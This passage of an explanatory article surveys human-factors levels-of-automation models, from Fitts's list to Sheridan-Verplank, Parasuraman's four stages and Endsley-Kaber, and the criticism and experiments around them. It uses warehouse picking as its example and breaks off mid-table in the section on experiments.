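# Levels-of-automation models and how work is actually divided between people and machines

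## How levels-of-automation models grade the division of work

Levels-of-automation models grade how much of a task a machine does, from fully manual to fully automatic. They come from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, and were applied early on to control systems such as undersea vehicles, aircraft and process plants. Engineers use them to describe systems and, more contentiously, to decide which parts to leave to people. A German survey published in 2022 concluded that workplaces often depart from the advice researchers have drawn from these models, by having software make decisions that people then carry out. Judging that conclusion requires knowing which divisions of work the models can describe.

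### Function allocation and Fitts's list

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task a person does and which a machine does. Research on it usually starts from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report that ten psychologists wrote for the US Air Navigation Development Board. It describes four possible arrangements for future control systems. People might have no operating role because the machinery runs itself. They might monitor automatic machinery and take over in emergencies. They might perform certain critical functions while semi-automatic machinery does most of the work. Or they might keep doing most of the critical tasks, with better displays and computers to help them.

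The psychologists distrusted having people monitor machines. People with nothing to do for long stretches become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot make intelligent decisions when something breaks. Fitts and his co-authors therefore proposed that machines should monitor people instead. For example, equipment would make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

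They looked for a general rule for dividing the work by comparing what people and machines each do better. The comparison became known as the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces its eleven statements, which are roughly as follows.

| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
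|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
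| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some entries were based on measurements. In one set of flight experiments, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft once they saw their instruments. An autopilot would have reacted much faster. The psychologists themselves described other entries as little better than informed opinion.

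Read literally, the list assigns each function to whichever party does it better. Fitts and colleagues qualified this by warning that nobody could foresee what engineers would later build, and some entries in the human column are now outdated. Crowston and Bolici describe in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work* how machine-learning systems now learn complex patterns from examples, where older software needed explicit if-then rules.

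De Winter and Dodou collect more fundamental objections to the Fitts list than that it is out of date. The list leaves out motivation, fatigue and the organisation around the job, and it gives no basis for assigning tasks that people and machines both do well or both do badly. Some critics reject the comparison altogether, because giving work to a computer changes the human job that remains and creates new strengths and weaknesses in it. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of why automation happens, which is that people automate work when a machine outperforms a person at it. That defence is reasonable if the list is read as a description of engineering history, but it is less useful to a designer who has to divide a particular job.

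A picker is a warehouse worker who collects the items in a customer's order from the shelves. Fitts's list suggests that a computer should calculate the shortest route and that a person should improvise when a shelf turns out to be empty. But it doesn't cover whether the computer should suggest the route or require the picker to follow it.

### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

The standard vocabulary for partial automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance. Undersea teleoperators spared divers the danger of deep water and were cheaper than crewed submersibles, which need a pressure hull and life support. But their arms were clumsy, the water was often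 too murky to see through, and many jobs differed each time, so fixed automation could not do them.

A fully autonomous robot would have removed the operator's difficulties, but Sheridan and Verplank thought that neither the devices nor the understanding to build them existed yet, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They instead proposed supervisory control, in which the work is partly automated and a person hands tasks to the machine and then watches over it. Their ten levels described the design options between manual control and full autonomy. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they were also countering the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not.

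Most later writers reproduce a condensed version of the scale from 2000. In paraphrase, its levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person takes every decision and action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
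7. The computer acts by itself and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

A picker with a paper list and no computer works at level 1. If a screen recommends one route and the picker may take another, the level is 4. A robot that fetches the goods and then reports to a supervisor operates at level 7. If it reports only when the supervisor asks, it operates at level 8.

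The original was more detailed than this list. Johnson and colleagues describe a three-page table with separate columns for the human and the computer and arrows between them. It was built from six functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person about it. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so a level applies to one decision, and a whole job may contain hundreds. Johnson and colleagues also point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. For example, a cart that drives itself to the right shelf is near the top of the scale for driving, even though a person may still do everything else the order requires.

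They also doubt that the numbers form a true ranking. Suppose the computer narrows the options to three and the person has no other way to learn about the rest. This is only level 3, but whoever does the filtering has much of the power over the outcome. They quote Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

### Four stages, each with its own level

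A single number cannot show which part of the task the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting a task into four functions, now usually called stages:

- Information acquisition is gathering data. For the picker, this means learning which items the customer ordered and where they are.
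- Information analysis is working out what the data imply, such as the length of each possible route or which aisles are blocked.
- Decision selection is choosing what to do next from the available options: here, which item to fetch next and which way to go.
- Action implementation is carrying out the chosen action: walking, reaching, lifting, putting the item in the box.

Each of the four stages in a system can have a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table below illustrates this with rough grades for four versions of the same warehouse order. In the compulsory version, a handheld device shows one shelf location at a time and doesn't show the next until the picker has scanned the right item.

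| How the order is picked | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, from a paper list | None | None | None | None |
| With a suggested route | High | High | Low | None |
| With compulsory step-by-step instructions | High | Full | Full | None |
| By a robot | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Acquisition is only "high" in the two middle rows because the picker still has to find the item on the shelf and notice if it is broken. The grades also depend on how finely the task is divided. The picker still chooses which hand to use and how to stack the box under compulsory instructions, so "full" decision selection refers to the choice of the next item and the route to it.

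Researchers sometimes combine levels and stages into one measure, the degree of automation, which rises when the level is higher or when a later stage is automated. The measure is convenient for comparing experiments, but it doesn't show the level of automation at each stage.

The stages also suit office jobs. Crowston and Bolici use them to describe a computer support specialist who receives and answers problem reports by email. Software supports the first and last stages, and the specialist does the thinking in between. Compulsory picking is close to the reverse, with software handling the middle stages and a person doing the physical work.

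### The Endsley-Kaber taxonomy and the problems behind it

Mica Endsley and David Kaber built a second ten-level scheme out of concern for situation awareness, which is a person's current knowledge of what the system and its surroundings are doing and will do next. Someone who only watches a machine tends to lose this awareness. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of taking over from automation after not doing the task for a while. The person notices the fault late, doesn't know what state the system is in, and may have lost the manual skill. For example, if warehouse robots stop after months without trouble, their supervisor has to find out which orders are half finished before anyone can pick up the rest.

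Two related terms, complacency and automation bias, concern trust. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) use "complacency" to mean excessive trust that the computer will work flawlessly. It usually develops around highly reliable equipment. One of their examples is the 1987 Northwest Airlines crash at Detroit, which killed all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wing flaps for take-off, relied on an automatic warning that failed to sound, and did not check for themselves. Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. A picker makes this error by taking an item from the shelf shown on the screen when the label on the box plainly names another product.

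Earlier designers had mostly assigned each task entirely to either the person or the machine. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored intermediate levels of automation to keep the operator involved. Their taxonomy divides control work into four functions: monitoring displays to perceive the system's status, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. The person or the machine can perform each function alone, or they can share it.

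| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
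| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

An airline pilot who dials in a heading, speed and altitude for the autopilot to hold is working at level 3, because the pilot decides and the machine executes. At level 7, the computer draws up the options and the person can only choose among them. A higher level does not always mean that the computer does more of every function. The computer generates the options alone at level 7 but shares that function with the person at level 8, and it handles implementation alone at level 3 but shares it at level 4.

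### The missing level

In machine-directed work, software selects the next step and a person carries it out. The compulsory version of the warehouse order is a clear example. The condensed ten-level scale has no level at which a person must carry out the computer's choice. Up to level 4, the computer offers or suggests options, and the person remains free to choose otherwise. From level 5 upwards, the computer carries out the action itself.

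Endsley and Kaber's table also appears to have no row for compulsory instructions, where the computer alone selects the action and the human alone implements it. The computer selects alone at levels 8, 9 and 10, where it also implements, and the human implements alone only at level 1, full manual control. A suggested route that a picker walks unaided has no exact row either, because at both levels where the computer helps to generate options and the human selects (4 and 5), the computer does at least some of the implementing.

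The origins of the schemes probably explain the gap. A mechanical arm on the seabed does the moving whether a person or a computer decides. Kaber and Endsley meant their taxonomy for piloting, air traffic control, teleoperation and advanced manufacturing, where operators also mostly act through equipment. The 1978 table also put the person in charge, which Johnson and colleagues infer because only the human could request options and only the computer had a duty to inform the other. In a warehouse where workers must follow a computer's instructions, the requests go from the computer to the worker.

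Of the three models, only the four-stage model can represent this split, by rating decision selection as fully automated and action implementation as not automated. The 1951 air traffic report mentions a similar arrangement, in which a type of airborne computer called the Zero Reader continually showed a pilot what bank and pitch changes to make on the approach to landing, and the pilot moved the controls. The computer was meant to reduce the pilot's workload, and a pilot could presumably disregard it, so its guidance was closer to advice than to the picker's compulsory instructions.

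The single scale can still apply if the task is redefined as dispatching pickers, with sending an instruction as the software's "action". Dispatching then sits at level 7 or above. This is a fair description of algorithmic management, the use of software to do all or part of a manager's tasks, such as assigning, monitoring or evaluating work. But the "person" on the scale is now the shift manager, whom the computer informs or ignores, and the picker counts only as part of the equipment.

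Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the single scale for a different reason. A line from human control to computer automation implies that more of one must mean less of the other, and he finds the same assumption in the US Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation. He proposes putting the two on separate axes. People who use a camera or a lift rely on a great deal of automation and still regard themselves as its operators. Machine-directed picking is a less welcome example of the two varying separately, since the picker does all of the physical work and has little say over it.

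An instruction may be compulsory for reasons that are not visible in the software. Two warehouses could run identical route-planning programs, one treating the route as advice and the other disciplining pickers who leave it. Decision selection would be automated at a low level in the first warehouse and fully in the second. The warehouses differ in job control, which is how far workers can decide the methods, pace, order and amount of their work.

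It also affects human oversight, a person's ability to understand, question, override or stop an automated system. Levels 5 to 7 of the ten-level scale are largely about oversight. The person approves the action at level 5, can veto it at level 6, and is told about it afterwards at level 7. A picker under compulsory instructions can stop the work by standing still, and will often see a crushed box or an empty shelf before the software has a record of it. The employer decides whether the picker may then do anything other than what the screen shows.

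## What the models prescribe, and whether they can guide design

A scale or a set of stages only describes how work is divided. Recommending a division also requires a view of which divisions turn out well. The most detailed view comes from the paper that introduced the four stages, in which Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an "objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

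Engineers already had simpler rules, two of which Inagaki (2003) describes in *Adaptive Automation*. Under leftover allocation, machines get every function that engineers know how to automate, and people get the rest. Under economic allocation, a machine gets a function only if automating it costs less than hiring a person. A warehouse follows the economic rule when it buys cheap route-planning software but keeps people because robot hands are expensive. Inagaki objects that both rules ignore the people, who may not know what they are responsible for and may get little satisfaction from the job.

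### The design procedure

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens put the effects on people first. Their procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The designer picks one of the four stages, such as decision selection.
2. The designer chooses a provisional level of automation for that stage.
3. The designer predicts what this level will do to the operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and changes the level if the prediction is bad.
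4. The designer checks what is left against the reliability of the automation and the cost of wrong decisions and actions.
5. The designer goes round again, for this stage and the others, until the levels settle.

The result is a range for each stage, with an upper and a lower limit.

A higher level of automation can reduce workload but do badly on the other three effects in step 3. Automation that sorts and summarises information usually reduces workload, but a system that needs a lot of typing at busy moments increases it. *Designing automation for human use*, a paper Parasuraman published in the same year, adds ease of integration with other systems to the checks in step 4.

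Air traffic control is the main worked example. The procedure allows a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, provided that the automation proves reliable. For example, software can project flight paths and warn that two aircraft will come too close. The procedure allows less automation for deciding how to resolve the conflict. A computer may recommend a turn or a climb, but the controller should choose, because a mistake could kill people and the controller has to take over if the computer fails.

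Even the first half of this advice carries some risk. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, describe an experiment in which air traffic controllers used a conflict warning of this kind. It helped them call out conflicts sooner, but in one scenario the software gave no warning because it had no information about a pilot's intention to change course. The controllers noticed that conflict very late or not at all. Those who missed it had looked at the radar less often than when they faced the same scenario without the software.

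The procedure allows some decisions to be automated. Parasuraman and colleagues define the risk of a decision as the harm an error would cause multiplied by its probability, and they regard low-risk decisions as strong candidates for high automation. Someone who had to approve every trivial choice might have no attention left for the serious ones. They also accept automated decisions when people could not react in time, as when a nuclear reactor detects a serious fault and lowers its own control rods, or when nobody has to step in after a failure. They advise a moderate level of automation for the remaining cases, in which errors would do serious harm, there is time to think, and a person has to step in when the automation fails.

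Endsley and Kaber reached a similar recommendation by considering what keeps an operator alert. Manual control can overload people, and full automation leaves them with nothing to do but watch. At intermediate levels, the computer takes some of the load, but the operator still does part of the job and so has a reason to keep following the situation. This should make the out-of-the-loop problem less severe.

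The effect of keeping a person involved depends largely on which part of the work they keep. Someone who has to choose between options needs to understand the situation, while someone who only carries out instructions may not. But handling things also gives people information, as in the example of the picker's crushed box. The argument for involvement therefore leaves open whether carrying out the action is enough, which is an important question for machine-directed work.

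### Comparing a person and a machine by expected cost

Step 4 calls for judgements about reliability and cost without saying how to combine them. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, supply a calculation for one kind of task, which is detecting failures. A miss is a failure that goes unnoticed, and a false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong. They compare the person and the machine by the expected value of their decisions, meaning the average over many cases. If *M* and *F* include the benefit lost by not deciding correctly, the comparison comes down to this:

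expected cost per check = *p* × *m* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

Here *p* is the probability that a failure is present, *m* is the probability of missing it, and *M* is the cost of a miss. Similarly, *f* is the probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. The person and the machine have different values of *m* and *f*, while *p*, *M* and *F* are the same for both. The job should go to the person or the machine, whichever has the lower expected cost.

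Suppose a warehouse wants to catch damaged goods before dispatch, and 1 item in 100 is damaged. A picker misses 20% of the damaged items and wrongly rejects 1% of the sound ones. A camera misses 5% and wrongly rejects 4%. A damaged item that reaches a customer costs £50, and rejecting a sound one costs £2. Over 10,000 items, the picker's mistakes cost £1,198 and the camera's cost £1,042, so the camera is slightly better.

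If only 1 item in 200 were damaged, the picker's mistakes would cost £699 and the camera's £921, so the job should go to the picker. Both would be as accurate as before, but the camera's many false alarms matter more when there is less damage to find. The two costs are equal when 1 item in 126 is damaged.

Raising the cost of a miss to £500 favours the camera, because it misses less. A high cost of error favours whoever makes fewer of the costly errors, so it is not in itself a reason to choose a human decision-maker. This seems to contradict the design procedure, in which costly errors are a reason to keep the person in charge.

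The conflict mostly goes away once the comparison includes ways for the person and the machine to work together. Sheridan and Parasuraman say that their method can also compare modes of automation. The table uses the same invented figures, with 100 damaged items in 10,000, and assumes that the picker and the camera make mistakes independently.

| Who can reject an item | Damaged items missed | Sound items rejected | Cost at £50 a miss | Cost at £500 a miss |
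|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picker alone | 20 | 99 | £1,198 | £10,198 |
| Camera alone | 5 | 396 | £1,042 | £3,292 |
| Either of them | 1 | 491 | £1,032 | £1,482 |
| Only both together | 24 | 4 | £1,208 | £12,008 |

When a miss costs £50, letting the picker reject items that the camera has passed saves £10 per 10,000 items, which would not pay for the picker's time. At £500 it saves £1,810. The design procedure's caution about costly errors makes sense in this case because the picker adds a second check rather than replacing the camera. The last row shows the risk of requiring approval. If the camera can reject an item only when the picker agrees, damaged goods get through whenever either of them misses the damage.

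Complacency would undo the gain in the third row. A picker who stops looking because the camera is usually right won't catch what it misses.

The formula also leaves out camera breakdowns. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models this kind of failure by adding up evidence from three sources: a baseline, human skill applied over a number of inspection steps, and an automated checker that may be working or disrupted. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the probability of missing an error is Φ(*a* − *b*√*I*), where *I* is the total evidence, *b* is the size of the error, *a* is a threshold that depends on the false-alarm rate, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

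In a made-up example, the false-alarm rate is 5%, the error has size 1, the baseline and the person together supply 4 units of evidence, and the checker supplies 12. All three together miss about 1% of errors, and misses rise to 36% without the checker. If loss of skill cuts the 4 units to 1, misses rise to 74% without the checker but only to about 2.5% while it works, so a manager looking at ordinary results would hardly notice the loss of skill.

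Sometimes the expected costs favor the same action whatever the person thinks. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control-room operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. If the operator agrees, the probability that the container is empty is 0.99997. Checking would waste about 750 shekels on average, while starting the cleaning at once has an expected loss of 0.14 shekels. Following the alert is still cheaper when the operator thinks it is wrong. The paper's measure of the operator's responsibility is therefore zero, even though the operator is present and formally free to refuse.

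### A test for following the advice

The procedure and the arithmetic together suggest a fairly plain test, though the papers themselves set no pass mark. Software may fix a choice if at least one of the following is true:

- Wrong choices are cheap or very unlikely.
- A person could not respond in time.
- Nobody has to catch the software's errors or take over when it fails.

In all other cases, the advice is that a person must be able to refuse the software's choice, and must have the information, time and skill to know when to refuse.

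An error should count as "cheap" only if its cost is low once everyone affected is counted. The formula includes a cost for each kind of error but doesn't specify whose losses to include, and an employer's figure may leave out a picker's injured back. Errors can also add up. One bad route wastes a minute, but a fault in the program may send every picker the wrong way all week.

The test says nothing about who carries out the action. Leaving the physical work to people while software decides is therefore not a departure in itself. Here is how the test applies to some examples:

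| Work | Are wrong choices costly? | Can the worker refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picker must follow a route but can report an empty shelf | No | In part | Follows the advice |
| A picker must follow a route and cannot skip a stop | No | No | Follows the advice |
| A pharmacy assistant packs the drug shown on a screen and may stop if the label looks wrong | Yes | Yes | Follows it, if the assistant has the time and training to check |
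| The same assistant loses pay for stopping and is the last check | Yes | Not in practice | Departs from it |

Machine-directed work therefore fails only in some cases, when errors have serious consequences, there is time for a person to respond, and the worker is supposed to catch the errors but cannot really refuse. The picker in the second row passes despite having almost no job control, because all four human effects in the procedure concern how well people perform. A dull job with no freedom can therefore pass. It also follows that, to establish a departure, a survey would have to record how serious the consequences of errors are and what happens to workers who refuse, not just that software decides and a person acts.

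The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of design rules published by the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2003, supports a stricter reading. It requires designers to keep the user in command and to give the user an active role at every level of automation. Users should also be able to override the automation unless there is no time for them to decide. Its reasons are that the user is ultimately responsible for the task and that automation can fail. If the picker counts as the user, compulsory picking breaks these rules however minor the errors are. But the reasoning fits pickers less well than air traffic controllers, because a picker who follows the screen usually isn't responsible for the route.

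Aviation also has something close to machine-directed work. When two aircraft are about to collide, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they are supposed to start within five seconds. Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4 because pilots may disregard the instruction when they are certain it is wrong. It passes the test because time is very short and the pilots can refuse.

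Refusing an automated instruction can make things worse. One of the 37 accidents that Sheridan and Nadler review is the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, where a pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the one from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system (TCAS). Leaving the action to people has risks too. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali in Colombia responded immediately to a warning that they were about to hit the ground, but they forgot to retract the speed brake, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki thinks that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash.

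### Substitution and interdependence

All of this assumes that designers can hand a function to a machine and know what will be left for the person. Dekker and Woods challenged that assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the Fitts list. They argued that automation changes the job rather than just replacing people in part of it. It creates new tasks and new ways to fail, and people change how they work in response. Designers should therefore ask how people and machines will work together, which they can't learn from a list of functions.

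The defenders of levels largely accept that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Parasuraman and colleagues had already written this, and it is why they begin with workload and awareness. Sheridan and Nadler go further and say the root problem is the belief that automation simply replaces people. They point out that a supervisor has to plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, step in when it fails and learn from experience.

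That reply is only partly convincing. The procedure prompts a designer to predict whether workload will rise or fall, but not to list the new tasks. Route software, for example, removes the picker's choice of route and adds scanning, reporting empty shelves and waiting for the screen to change. A designer could grade all four stages correctly and still forget to include a button for reporting an empty shelf.

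Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich proposed a method in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018) that would probably catch this. They start from interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other during a task. The designer splits the work into small steps and records who can do each one, how reliably, and who could help. The designer then works out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct for that help to be given. For the empty shelf, the analysis would show that only the picker can see the problem and only the software can change the route, so the design needs to let the picker report the gap and the software respond.

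This is much closer to what an engineer has to build. But it takes more work, and it gives no general forecast of how well people will perform, which the levels were supposed to offer. This approach also often treats computers as teammates, an idea Shneiderman rejects. He thinks computers should support people's work and that treating them as partners distracts designers from this.

### The 2018 debate

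Most of these disagreements appeared in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who helped create one of the two ten-level schemes, opened it with a critical review of the approach. He accepted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results and that models based on how people process information might not describe operators of complex systems. He wanted more research in realistic settings and more detailed models. But he did not want to drop levels yet, because they were convenient and designers had nothing better.

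Christopher Miller's reply, *The Risks of Discretization* (2018), was about the levels themselves. Any scheme that sorts designs into a few numbered levels, even a good one, leaves out differences between designs at the same level. In the warehouse, for example, a system that suggests a route and explains it has the same level as one that suggests a route and flashes red when the picker ignores it.

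Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, wanted researchers to consider giving up the theory. They had spent twenty years testing automation in realistic simulators of complex plants and found the models of little use for predicting what happened. They doubted that finer levels would help, since those would need even more data, and they quoted a 1985 warning that the necessary data on human performance did not exist and probably never would. The expected-cost formula has the same difficulty, because it requires measuring the misses and false alarms for each task.

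Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned the experiments that seemed to support the models. The main statistical review covered 18 studies, and only four used participants other than students. They concede that the predictions may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but they doubt that the predictions hold for aircraft, power stations and other complex workplaces.

Their evidence on usefulness to designers comes from aviation and oil drilling. Several airlines had written policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy. After some experience, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. They changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group spent five or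 six meetings reviewing both ten-level schemes. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone found the idea useful, nobody said yes.

Jamieson and Skraaning warn against using a separate scale for each stage or each piece of equipment. With enough scales, researchers can describe any system accurately, but each system becomes a special case and the general predictions disappear. Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to build prototypes, test them with experienced operators and draw principles from the results. When they were planning for highly automated nuclear plants, for example, research on levels gave them no useful guidance on whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that communicated for all of them.

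Three of the people who had built the models answered Kaber in different ways, and Sheridan conceded the most. EE World Online's summary of the issue quotes him as saying that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience, art, and trial and error. He had expressed a related doubt earlier, when he and Nadler wrote that no single level guarantees safety.

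In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the predictions. In his model, routine performance improves and workload falls as the degree of automation rises, but people lose situation awareness and cope worse when the automation fails. He argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of this model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Experiments can test this claim.

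Endsley answered that designers cannot avoid choosing a level of automation, because any system that shares work between people and computers has one, even if the designer never thought about it. In *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018), she treats the level as one of several design decisions, along with when control should pass between the person and the machine and how finely the person can direct what the machine does.

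The timing of handovers matters because a fixed division of work is often impractical. Inagaki gives the example of pilots who steer and control altitude themselves at take-off, pass one or both functions to the automation during the flight, and may take one back for the landing. But the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found relatively few guidelines to help designers allocate functions when the level of automation changes during operation.

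The critics argue persuasively that the models predict poorly in complex work. A designer can't use the scale to work out how many errors level 4 will prevent compared with level 6. Their criticism applies less to the advice about responsibility, which doesn't need a precise forecast, only the knowledge that people struggle to catch errors when they lack information, practice or permission to stop. The airlines' new policy fits this advice, since it returned the choice of automation to the pilots.

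### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman sorts designs by his two axes, human control and computer automation. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low control, which suits them because there is no time to intervene. Playing the piano involves high control and low automation, and people who do it want the mastery for its own sake. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he recommends high levels of both.

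He also marks two danger zones, excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Pilots could hardly refuse the software's decisions, because the manual did not mention it and they had no training in switching it off. To prevent excessive human control, he approves of systems that stop train drivers from speeding on curves. Such a system overrules the driver but would still pass the test above, because slowing a train unnecessarily does little harm.

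Shneiderman is less fair when he says the four-stage model's underlying message is that full automation is the goal, because the model's procedure limits how far decisions are automated where errors have serious consequences and people must take over. His own chart also doesn't make clear where machine-directed work such as compulsory picking belongs on the automation axis, since the software makes all the routing decisions but does none of the lifting.

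The chart is more useful for redesigning the job. Its two axes can show a design in which the software still calculates the best route for every order, but the picker can change the sequence or skip a blocked aisle. On a single scale, giving the picker more say looks like a step back towards paper lists.

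## Experiments on levels of automation

The design advice assumes that people who keep a share of the decisions will follow events better and cope better when the automation fails. Researchers test this by giving people different shares of the same task and then taking the automation away. In most of these experiments, automation helps while it works. The results conflict on what happens when it stops, especially when the participants are professionals doing something close to their real job.

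### Thirty students and a screen of moving boxes

In an early experiment, Endsley used an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, to automate a navigation task. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept, so intermediate levels of automation looked promising.

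Kaber and Endsley then tested all ten levels of their taxonomy on 30 university students. Coloured boxes of various sizes moved across a screen at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy.

Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped three times, for a minute each, and the student had to work by hand. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

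| Measure | Levels that did better | Levels that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of boxes worked on | 2 and 3, where the computer only helped to carry out the student's choices | Manual control, and levels where the computer also helped with strategy |
| Boxes that reached the centre | 7 and 8, which had the fewest | Manual control, which had the most |
| Recovery after the automation stopped | Levels where the student still dealt with boxes one at a time | 3 and 8, which used a queue of boxes |
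| Understanding of priorities and progress | 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer chose or helped to choose | All the others, including manual control |

No level of automation did best on every measure. At level 3, students lined up boxes in advance and the computer eliminated them, which worked very well until the computer stopped. Kaber and Endsley think the students were concentrating on upcoming boxes and missed what was happening at that moment.

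Some of the results go against the usual advice. Students understood the situation better when the computer chose the next box or helped to choose it, probably because they had more time to look at the screen. Who chose made little difference to performance in normal operation. Students who picked from the computer's options at level 7 did about as well as students at level 9, where the computer picked. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) also reports that workload was lower when the computer chose, and that people and computers did worse when they drew up the options together than when either did it alone. This suggests that sharing a function is not automatically better than assigning it to one party.

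The 1999 paper's most useful finding for machine-directed work is that automating the carrying out of actions helped most in normal running, but people who no longer did that part recovered worse when the automation failed. The experiment can't show whether choosing the actions or carrying them out kept the students ready to take over. At every level where they did some of the implementing (1, 2 and 4), they also did the choosing, and no student carried out choices that the computer had made. The finding is therefore less encouraging than it seems for pickers, who still walk, reach and lift.

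*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which pilots always did the tracking and monitoring tasks by hand, and a computer helped only with targeting. Under full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot released the weapon. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves. Releasing a weapon is a decision as well as an action, so these pilots were not simply following the computer's instructions.

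Regular spells of manual work are another way to keep people involved. In Kaber's doctoral experiment, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people did a control task while also watching a gauge. The automation operated at one of five levels, for anywhere from none to all of the time. The share of time had little effect on awareness or performance compared with the level, and mainly changed how demanding people found the work and how well they watched the gauge. An hour of manual routing each day might therefore do less for warehouse supervisors' awareness than changing what the software does the rest of the time.

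### The lumberjack effect

Chance can easily sway experiments this small, and their results conflict. One response is to combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe the meta-analysis of 18 studies they published in 2014. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens's model predicts this effect, in which more automation helps while it works but does more damage when it fails.

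Each study had to compare at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the versions within each study by degree of automation and gave manual work a rank of zero. For example, a compulsory picking route would rank above a suggested one, because the software does at least as much at every stage and more of the deciding. The method can't rank two versions if one automates an early stage heavily and the other automates a later stage lightly, but none of the 18 studies made that comparison.

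The researchers then ranked the results of each study, treating versions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher result, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern. If a study compares three versions and the most automated one does better than the other two, which are tied, tau is 0.82. This value doesn't depend on the size of the improvement, so the averages below show how consistent the effects are, not how large.

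| Outcome | Studies | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
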